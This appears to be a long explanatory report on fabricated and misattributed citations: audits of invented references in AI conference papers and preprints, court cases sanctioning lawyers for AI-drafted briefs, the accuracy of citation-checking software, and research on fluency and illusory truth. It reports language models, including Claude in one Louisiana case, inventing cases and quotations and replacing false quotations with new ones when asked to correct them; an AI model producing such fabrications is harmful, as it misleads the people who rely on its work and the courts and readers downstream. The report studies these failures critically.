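The main example of identifier hijacking is a supposed 2021 preprint about "EFL", a method for learning from a few examples. Its citation includes a working number from arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, but the number belongs to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of methods for prompting language models. The number fits the claimed date because arXiv numbers begin with the year and month, and this one begins with 2107, for July 2021. The survey's subject is also close to that of the supposed preprint.

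Ansari ranks this as the hardest type to detect because the link opens a real paper. But that paper's title and authors don't match the citation, so the link should mislead only people or programs that check whether it works without comparing those details.

"Hijacking" also suggests more cunning than the error requires. An arXiv number consists of the year and month followed by a serial number, which the archive assigns in order. The serial number in the EFL reference is above 13,000, so a model that made up any lower number for July 2021 would also have landed on a real paper. Of the 100 references on GPTZero's list, 16 have a complete arXiv number. The staff found that 13 of these open a different paper, and they reported none as dead. A working arXiv link is therefore almost no evidence that a reference is real. DOIs have no such dense sequence, so an invented one usually fails, and a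 dead DOI is a strong warning. The staff judged the DOI to be fake or non-existent in four of the five references that had one.

### Does every fake combine several faults?

Ansari's central finding is that all 100 references combined several types of failure, which would explain how they got past peer review. A reviewer who checks one feature, such as how the title sounds, can still be reassured by another.

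The 100% figure follows partly from the method. Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary code, so no fake could be recorded as having a single fault. The most common pair of codes also comes close to describing the same fault twice. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 had semantic hallucination as their secondary code, and any wholly invented reference whose title suits the subject meets both definitions.

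The codes also depend on the judgement of one person, Ansari, who did all the coding over three days and compared the text of each reference with GPTZero's comments. Without a second coder, we don't know how often another reader would have chosen differently. Some totals are hard to reproduce. Ansari recorded identifier hijacking as a primary or secondary fault in 33 references, but only 22 of the 100 contain a complete DOI, arXiv number or web address. Perhaps the 33 include journal volumes and pages that belong to other articles, since GPTZero's staff found a few of those. Six references contain obvious placeholder text, yet Ansari treated it as the most noticeable fault in only two.

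Ansari did not observe any reviewers. The paper describes three shortcuts that a hurried reviewer might take: judging whether the title sounds right, clicking on the link, and looking for familiar names. These are reasonable guesses, but the data cannot test them because all 100 references got through review. To learn which features help a fake get through, a researcher would have to compare these references with fakes that reviewers caught.

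Fakes in papers still under review come closer to such a comparison. GPTZero had earlier found more than 50 invented references in submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference. According to Ansari, some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. The company later screened the submissions with the organisers. Naddaf and Quill report that it checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for human review. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference. The organisers rejected the papers with confirmed fakes but declined to say how many there were. Because software found these references, they do not show what reviewers notice without it.

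### How common are invented references at conferences?

Several teams counted invented references in larger samples in 2026. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a tool called RefChecker and ran it on accepted papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). The tool looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it cannot find. The researchers counted a reference as a likely fake only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names.

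Xu and colleagues compared only titles. They flagged any reference whose title was less than about 90% similar to the nearest real one, then checked the flagged references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) looked for invented references at language technology conferences. The table compares their results with those of RefChecker and GPTZero.

| Audit | Papers | Earlier rate | Rate in 2025 |
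|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 at eight AI and security conferences | 0.76% to 0.98% of papers a year, 2020–2024 | 1.61% of papers |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | nearly 18,000 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | about 0.3% of papers, 2024 | 2.6% of papers |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 at NeurIPS | not measured | 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | accepted papers at four conferences | lower at several venues before ChatGPT | about 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had two or more |

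The two figures for NeurIPS are far apart, and the higher one counts only papers with at least two likely fakes. GPTZero's figure is a minimum, because the company published 100 confirmed cases but claims to have found hundreds. RefChecker's is an estimate that relies on software, and such software raises many false alarms. When Xu and colleagues checked their 2,530 flagged references, they found only 739 invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, manually confirmed 30 fabricated references, but most of the suspicious ones were real works with mismatched details or ordinary citation mistakes. RefChecker's web search should remove many of these false alarms, so the NeurIPS rate is at least 1% and could be several times that.

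Xu and colleagues provide the most useful baseline. Long before chatbots could write references, nearly 1% of papers at these conferences contained a reference that nobody could trace or whose title was badly wrong. That is more than half the 2025 rate. The baseline probably includes some genuine works. The second most repeated title that the researchers classed as invalid, "Reduction of a Game with Complete Memory to a Matrix Game", appears to be a real article from 1962 that game theorists still cite.

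### How common are they in the wider literature?

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest audit, of 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. They covered three archives of unreviewed papers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN, mainly for social science) and a tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Like Xu and colleagues, they tested only whether the title existed, but they never decided whether any particular reference was fake:

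1. They searched for each title in a catalogue built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. After another search, 1.54% had no match.
3. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a title if they found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with that title.
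4. They compared the remaining unmatched share with its level before language models came into wide use, and attributed the excess to fabrication.

In simplified form, the last step is

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

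Subtracting the baseline removes ordinary errors only if those errors stayed constant. The researchers found that fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation without proving it. The title test would also count many chimeric references as genuine, including about a dozen of GPTZero's 100 that have a real title but wrong authors or other false details.

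In a separate audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The proportion of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice the audit's total.

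The difference probably comes from which references each team could check. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of their 126 million. Only five of GPTZero's 100 have a DOI, so if biomedical fakes are similar, that audit didn't cover most of them. The excess in the other study may also have causes besides AI. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the *Lancet* researchers thought paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers) and changes in journal indexing might have added to the increase they saw.

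Naddaf and Quill's estimate comes from a sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, which *Nature*'s reporters and Grounded AI drew from five large publishers. It uses neither identifiers nor a baseline. Software ranked the publications by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 seemed to cite only genuine publications, and 13 were unclear. The 65 are about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. If that rate held for all of the roughly seven million publications that appeared that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The real figure is probably higher, because the reporters checked only 100 publications and large publishers have more resources for checking references.

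Most of the affected papers contain only a few fakes. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In GPTZero's list, 49 of the 53 papers have one or two invented references, and the worst has 13. As in the *Flycatcher* brief, a reader who samples a few references will usually find genuine ones.

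Publication doesn't remove many fabricated references either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained.

### How a fake gains credibility by being repeated

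An invented reference can acquire more real features after publication. The search engine Google Scholar also lists works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Once a published paper cites an invented article, that article may get its own entry, which later authors may take as proof that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024. Their audit would miss a widely cited fake, because it accepted titles that several papers had cited. Xu and colleagues argue that each new citation also makes a fake look more credible to readers, which is plausible, but they did not test this on anyone.

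Nonexistent references can spread without a language model. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), a post on the website of Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies research metrics, describes an article that does not exist but had been cited for years. In 2018 and 2019, 19 journal articles cited it. Of the 11 available in full, three listed it as a reference but never mentioned it in the text. Such entries probably came from a copied list or a template.

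Xu and colleagues traced a similar error to its likely source. They found 16 papers at three AI conferences that cite "Augmix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". The real paper, from 2020, is called "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". OpenReview, the site where many AI conferences run their peer review, has a button that supplies a ready-made reference, and it gave the wrong title for this paper. Of the authors Xu and colleagues surveyed, 73% took their references from a similar button on Google Scholar. Readers can still find AugMix because it exists, but authors can copy a reference to an invented paper just as easily.

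Ansari traced one of the 100 NeurIPS references to an earlier document. The reference names a nonexistent 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d" and appears in a paper on NFL-BA, a method for mapping a camera's surroundings when the light moves with the camera. Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues (2024) had described the method in a preprint, *NFL-BA*, and according to Ansari its first version contained the same invented reference. Ansari treats the preprint as a separate paper and suggests that a language model learned the fake reference from it during training, then reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors. Ansari calls this "contamination inheritance".

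The preprint and the NeurIPS paper are versions of the same work by the same authors, who probably carried the reference over from their own draft. A model may have invented the reference, but nothing suggests that another model learned it. Fake references could still spread through training, since developers use the open archives that Zhao and colleagues audited, but this example does not show that they do.

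The author named in a chimeric reference is often best placed to recognise it. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. Naddaf and Quill report that he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. The journal corrected the reference in March after Cabanac reported it. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the corrupted version and that it had slipped in during drafting, although the authors had reviewed and verified ChatGPT's suggestions. Cabanac could spot the error because he knew his own publications, but nobody is notified when a model invents the authors as well.

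## What if the source is real but does not say what it is cited for?

In March 2025, lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited Sears v. Rutishauser, 102 Ill. 2d 402 (1984), for the rule that courts must reduce damages that rest on speculation. The case exists, and a search for its name finds it, but it has nothing to do with reducing damages. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a defendant may question the plaintiff's doctor about how many patients the plaintiff's lawyer had sent him and how much the doctor earned for his work.

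Sears is a misattributed citation, so it passes the existence checks that expose Varghese and the "Frankenstein" references. Most readers will find the fault only by reading the case, because few already know what it says. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105.

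### Four ways to misuse a real source

Misattributed citations contain different kinds of errors, and some are much easier to detect than others. The Chambers example in the table comes from a Colorado lawsuit that Liu and colleagues describe. The other three come from the Housing Authority's brief.

| Fault | How the writer used the source | What the source contains | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
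| Invented quotation | Chambers v. NASCO, with a quotation about the power "to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" | no such words | searching the text for the words |
| Reversed holding | Barry v. Owens-Corning, as a ruling that cut an excessive award | a refusal to cut a $12 million award | reading the outcome |
| Unrelated source | Sears v. Rutishauser, on speculative damages | a ruling on questioning a doctor | reading almost any part |
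| Right claim, wrong source | Thompson v. Gordon, on excluding evidence that would unfairly prejudice a jury | a ruling on an engineering contract | reading the case, which few will bother to do |

An unrelated source is the easiest to catch once someone opens it, because the first page or two usually show what the dispute was about. A hijacked identifier also leads to an unrelated source, but in that case the title alone shows the mismatch.

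A quick check can miss a reversed holding. The brief cited Barry on remittitur, a judge's reduction of a jury's award. The real opinion contains the sentence "We will not vacate the award or order a remittitur." A hurried lawyer who searched the opinion for "remittitur" and stopped after finding the word would be reassured.

Anyone with the full text can search it for a quotation in seconds. A failed search doesn't quite prove that the quotation is invented, since the writer may have changed a word to fit the sentence, or the scan may be poor. Invented quotations tend to suit their source. For example, Chambers is a leading case on judges' power to punish bad faith, so a lawyer who knows it would find nothing odd in the false quotation.

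Expert knowledge helps even less when the claim is right but the cited source does not support it. Trial lawyers know that judges can exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence, so they have little reason to look up Thompson. The argument is still sound, but a reader who turns to Thompson for the limits of the rule will not find them. The brief also quoted words that do not appear in Thompson, so a single citation can have more than one of these faults.

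### Where one court drew the line

Judges disagree about which of these errors to call fabrication. In April 2026 Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, had to decide how many citations in two briefs by the lawyer Tricia Lindsay were invented. His opinion in Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces at length, leaves out three kinds of error:

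- a real case that supports the point but is not at the volume and page given, which he treated as a possible typing error
- an otherwise correct citation with the wrong case name
- a real case on the same topic whose holding the brief "completely mischaracterized"

He counted a citation as fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not where Lindsay said it was and had nothing to do with her point.

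This makes relevance the test for a wrong page number. The reasoning is sound, because a lawyer who read a case and mistyped its number will still have cited a relevant case, while a model that makes up a number will usually land on an irrelevant one. But the judge then had to run support checks to decide whether a case existed as cited. The definition also leaves out some of the most damaging errors, as Gorenstein acknowledged when he called mischaracterised holdings "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions". Under his definition, only two of the Housing Authority's errors would clearly count as fabrications.

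Lindsay told the court that she manually checked case names and numbers in legal databases and verified that each authority supported its point. She also admitted that eleven citations were inaccurate. Gorenstein concluded that she had used an AI program without checking what it produced, and fined her $2,500.

### One invented case and fourteen real ones

The Housing Authority's brief shows how an invented case can draw attention away from misattributed ones. After a jury awarded $24 million to the families of two children who suffered brain damage from lead paint, the brief asked the trial judge, Thomas Cushing, to undo the verdict. Its most useful authority was Mack v. Anderson, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed the kind of evidence that Cushing had excluded. The brief cited the case as 441 Ill. App. 3d 819, but "Ill. App." stands for the reports of a lower court,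 the Appellate Court, so the brief contradicted itself about which court had decided the case.

The families' lawyer reported in May that Mack did not exist. In June the Authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, admitted this and blamed one lawyer's use of ChatGPT. In July Larry Mason, the partner who had signed the brief, told Cushing three times that the problem was limited to one case. Five days later the families' lawyer filed a motion listing fourteen citations in the same brief to real cases that did not support the claims. The Authority agreed to withdraw six of them.

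Cushing described five of the fourteen cases in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) and accepted the families' account of each. Besides *Barry*, *Sears* and *Thompson*, they include *Hollis v. R. Latoria Construction*, which the brief described as approving a cut in an excessive award, though the court actually ordered a new trial because the award was too small. The brief cited the fifth, *Johnson v. Mers*, as upholding a smaller award for pain and suffering, but that case never went to trial. The motion also listed a dozen false quotations or wrong citations in two of the firm's earlier filings, along with a second invented case.

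The firm learned about Mack 58 days before the July hearing, and Cushing found no sign that Mason had read the other cases in that time. Mason said he had checked the brief for typing errors and factual accuracy, and that nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". Cushing accepted his point about the number of cases, but not as an excuse for failing to check Mack, a previously unknown and favourable ruling on the trial's main evidentiary dispute.

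It is uncertain how many of these errors came from ChatGPT. The firm attributed only the two invented cases to it and did not explain the rest. Danielle Malaty, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, said she worked on all three filings without checking the cases it gave her. The fourteen citations are therefore good evidence of the errors a team of partners missed, but weaker evidence of the errors a model makes.

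The families' lawyer spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors and seeking sanctions, or about two hours for each error he listed. Cushing wrote that the errors would not have come to light without this work. He ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck out the section of the brief on reducing the award.

### Asking the model to fix its own quotations

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (2026), a Louisiana injury case, W. Paul Wilkins, a lawyer for the injured man, had Claude draft a brief. He gave the draft to a law clerk, who checked it and found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them. According to the sanctions order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the second draft contained new fabrications, and Wilkins filed it without reading it.

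The Straits Times reports that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. himself found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, although he granted part of the motion. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every quotation before filing.

The failed correction fits the way models generate text. Unless the software gives the model the text of the ruling, the model can only replace a false quotation with another plausible one, even if a clerk lists the errors. The order does not establish whether Claude had access to the rulings in this case.

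Similar errors have come from well-resourced lawyers. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the opposing party noticed that a federal government lawyer's brief contained false quotations and misstated the holdings of cases, and the court agreed. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief, written largely by AI, that contained quotations and assertions the case law did not support.

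### How often do people do this without AI?

Human authors often miscite real sources too. Medical researchers have measured this for decades by choosing references from journal articles, reading the cited sources and judging whether they support the claims. When a source doesn't support the claim, they call it a quotation error, even if the article contains no quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 such studies, which together checked 32,000 references.

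Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had pooled 28 studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). They estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%), split about evenly between major errors (11.9% of all references) and minor ones (11.5%). The studies varied widely, but the lowest estimate was still 6.7%. Fewer than one in six problems came from indirect references, where an author cites an article that merely repeats someone else's finding.

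Before chatbots existed, roughly one reference in eight in published medical papers seriously misstated its source. Invented sources were much rarer. Xu and colleagues audited AI and security conferences and found that fewer than one paper in a hundred had even one reference they could not trace. The fields differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers never did much to stop misattributed citations.

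*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility" and that the sources behind them are occasionally imaginary. According to the article, doctors and the public are most exposed to quotation errors because they do not specialise in the narrow topic and are less likely to notice a wrong claim.

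### How often do models do it?

Models can now attach working links to their answers, but the linked sources may not support the claims they are cited for. SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation, tested whether the sources that models cited for medical statements supported those statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that valid links did not guarantee full support, even for models that retrieve documents before they answer.

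In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed on about 30% of claims, compared with 25% of references in medical journals. The two figures are not really comparable, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and counted claims whose source does not exist, while the medical figure includes minor errors. Still, the comparison suggests that a model with search can produce unsupported citations at a rate that medical journals already tolerated. Without search, the model did much worse than human authors.

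Models do worst when they have only a citation. Liu and colleagues checked 300 statements from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers gave models a case's volume, page and year and asked for its main holding. Only 42 were correct. The test was harsh because the models did not get the case's name, and it used models from 2024 or earlier. But it shows how little models can work out about a case's holding from its citation, and some users ask for this kind of summary.

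### What software can check by matching records

Authors and editors can check that references exist with the same kind of software the conference audits used, which flags any reference without a close match in a database. *HalluCitation Matters* concluded that simple title matching is enough to detect invented references in conference papers.

Genuine references cause more trouble. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, such as an untraceable source, a wrong title or a broken DOI. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

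| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef did no better than a tool that flagged every reference, which would have been right 32% of the time. This may be because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of language technology conferences. Badalova and Mayr trace many of the false alarms to errors in reading references from PDF files and to gaps in the databases.

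In ordinary use the share of correct flags would be much lower, because most reference lists contain few bad references. If *p* is the share of references that are bad, *r* the share of bad ones that the tool catches and *f* the share of good ones that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

RefChecker flagged 97% of the bad references (*r* = 0.97) but also 51% of the good ones (*f* = 0.51). If one reference in a hundred is bad, only about 2% of its flags would be right, so a person would have to check about 50 flagged references to find one bad one. These rates are rough, since 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, but they explain why the large audits combined software with further filtering or checks by hand.

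Tests that use only fake references make checkers look better than they are, because they can't show how often a checker would wrongly flag genuine ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that compares references with Semantic Scholar, a large index of academic papers. When tested on the 100 fake NeurIPS references that Ansari classified, the tool marked 66 as likely inventions and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. The paper notes that this split closely matches the sizes of Ansari's two largest categories, but it doesn't claim that the same references fall into each group. Given the doubts about Ansari's categories, the match is probably a coincidence.

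Legal databases have similar gaps. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere, and confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

### What software can check by reading

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the full text of the source and some way to judge what it implies. Researchers usually give a model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it.

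*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses this scheme in a test set of 3,396 claims about court decisions. The set has twice as many contradicted claims as either of the other kinds. Some of its unaddressed claims contain an invented detail that fits the case, such as the length of a sentence, the date of a motion or the trial judge's name. Others describe the court as declining to consider an argument that nobody made. No passage in the decision conflicts with such a claim, so a checker can reject it only after reading the whole text and finding no support for it.

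The most detailed results for law come from the planted-error test by Liu and colleagues. In their paper, GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented rulings and 53% of the wrong page references. The figures for quotations and page references are well above those in their earlier blog post, so these two results depend heavily on the version of the test.

GPT-5 also flagged many passages that were correct. The trade-off is between recall, the share of planted errors that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

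| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 17% |

Precision would probably be lower on real briefs. The researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts to balance the test, and a typical brief has far fewer errors. The planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The researchers had a model alter quotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms. False quotations in real filings are often whole sentences that appear nowhere in the ruling, and these should be easier to find.

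Some limits don't come from the models. About 20% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Checking also takes time. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Experts also sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the planted misrepresentations, the two experts agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline. Real briefs contain more borderline cases, because lawyers routinely stretch a ruling as far as they think a judge will allow. If a checker flagged every stretch, invented holdings would be hard to find among the many examples of ordinary advocacy, but ignoring stretches would also let through some claims that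 reverse what a court held.

For now the software is most useful for deciding what to read first. A lawyer who looked up every passage that Claude Code flagged in this test would have found a real error about three times in four, but Claude Code did not flag 37% of the errors.

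## Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

LoDuca and Cranford checked their filings for flow and grammar, which language models rarely get wrong. Smooth text may also make a claim more believable. Since 1977, psychologists have published evidence that greater processing fluency, or ease in taking in a statement, makes people more likely to believe it.

### Why ease might feel like truth

When people read a statement, they also sense how much effort it takes. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list many things that affect this effort, including the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A logical argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is sometimes a good reason to believe something. But people are more sensitive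 to the feeling of ease than to its source, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Someone who finds a claim easy because they read it yesterday may take that ease as a sign that the claim is true.

Psychologists disagree about why a claim that is easy to read seems true. On one account, people mistake ease for familiarity and assume that a familiar claim is probably right. On another, people have learned from experience that ease and truth go together. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that ease and truth often do go together. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people meet the true version more often than any particular false one.

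Ease plays a smaller role in a third account, the referential theory. Under this theory, a statement seems true when the things it mentions are already connected in the reader's memory, and repetition strengthens those connections.

### Clear print and repeated statements

Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999) is the classic test of whether print that is easier to read is enough to make a statement seem truer. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared in strong blue or red, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations by a later estimate.

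In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them true any more often. After pooling their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought.

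The evidence that repetition makes a claim seem true is much stronger. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements that few people would know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements, and on average they rate the old ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested it in a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. The 567 participants gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect appeared immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

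Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as *g*, the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

chance that a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a new one = Φ(*g*/√2),

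where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates.

| Studies included | *g* | Chance that the repeated statement gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| All, corrected for small-study bias | 0.37 | 60% |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 61% |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 55% |
| Participants did an unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 | 62% |
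| Participants judged truth at first reading | 0.10 | 53% |
| Statements came with a sign that they were false | −0.18 | 45% |

The literature probably overstates the effect. Small studies with null results seem to be missing, and an earlier review found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect. After Ye and colleagues corrected for this, the effect remained close to the lower estimate of a 2010 meta-analysis (0.39). Their subgroup figures do not adjust for other differences between studies, so they are only roughly comparable.

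### Easily pronounced names

The names in a reference are where ease of reading could matter most directly. In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) took real first names and surnames from newspapers and websites in 18 countries and recombined them within each country. Students rated how easy the names were to pronounce, and the researchers chose nine pairs, each with an easy and a difficult name from the same part of the world, such as Andrian Babeshko and Yevgeny Dherzhinsky. The easy and difficult names had almost the same average number of syllables. Other students found the easy names slightly more familiar and rated people with those names as less risky and less dangerous.

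In the main experiment, 105 psychology students in New Zealand judged 16 trivia claims. The screen showed a name for two seconds ("Andrian Babeshko said:"), and then a claim such as "Turtles are deaf" appeared beside it. The students judged 55% of claims true when the name was easy to read and 50% when it was difficult. For the false claims alone, the figures were 49% and 45%.

Newman and colleagues concluded that easy names had made the claims more believable, because people in earlier testing had answered these questions correctly 52% of the time. That baseline is weak because it measures correct answers, not how often people said "true". It is also at or near the edge of the confidence intervals for both kinds of name (52% to 59% for easy names, 46% to 53% for difficult ones). Difficult names may instead have made the claims less believable. The experiment also used only 16 names, and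 the statistical test treated them as fixed, so the result might not hold for other names.

Later work on names suggests a similar effect, but it measures other outcomes, such as trust and perceived danger. *Make It Short and Easy*, a study of online sellers' usernames, reviews experiments in which people playing games for money trusted partners with easily pronounced names more. It also cites work showing that people judge food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more dangerous. Earlier experiments by Newman and colleagues found that an uninformative photograph beside a claim also made it seem truer.

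### How far does knowledge protect a reader?

Newman and colleagues expected people to rely less on ease when they had better evidence, such as their own knowledge. Research on repetition only partly supports this. According to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, most studies used trivia, but the effect also appeared when people already knew whether the statements were true. In the climate research, repetition made sceptical claims more believable even to people who accepted climate science. Ye and colleagues report that the effect persists when researchers reward accurate answers. It is less consistent for extremely implausible statements.

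Knowledge seems to help most when people have a reason to use it. Repetition had almost no effect on participants who had judged whether a statement was true when they first read it, perhaps because the task made them recall what they knew. That benefit fades after about two days. Repetition may have a smaller effect on headlines because people are already wary of news on social media.

Ease should also lose its influence when people can see that it comes from something irrelevant. Ye and colleagues list warnings about the illusory truth effect among the methods researchers have used to reduce it. A general warning that some statements might be false made no measurable difference in their pooled data. That fits the theory, because such a warning does not explain why a particular statement feels easy.

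Someone who knows that a chatbot wrote a text can attribute its smoothness to the chatbot. Reviewers often don't know this, and they may draw the wrong conclusion from the prose. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text.

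### Polished answers

Good prose used to take education and effort, so it was a fair but imperfect sign of a competent author. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that language models have removed the need for either, but readers still trust polished writing as if it required both. They call this the "Fluency Trap". In their experiment with 81 participants, people who had no other cues gave polished fabrications an average score of 6.28 and accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

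That result shows that readers could not tell polished fabrications from accurate texts. It is weaker evidence that the polish misled them, because the researchers did not compare smooth and clumsy versions of the same fabrication.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) is a closer test of polish. Readers saw either an original scientific text or a version that a long chain of AI systems had rewritten. They rated the rewritten version as more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive. But the models had also made hedged statements more assertive, so some of the extra credibility came from lost caveats. Readers' intentions to act on the texts did not rise in proportion.

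Writers also seem to respond to readability. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts drafted by either humans or AI. They were more confident in their work on the AI drafts, and most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the editors found the text. Reviewers were no more likely to accept the abstracts that began as AI drafts, but the editing may have brought both groups up to the same standard, so this is only modest evidence that polish doesn't sway reviewers.

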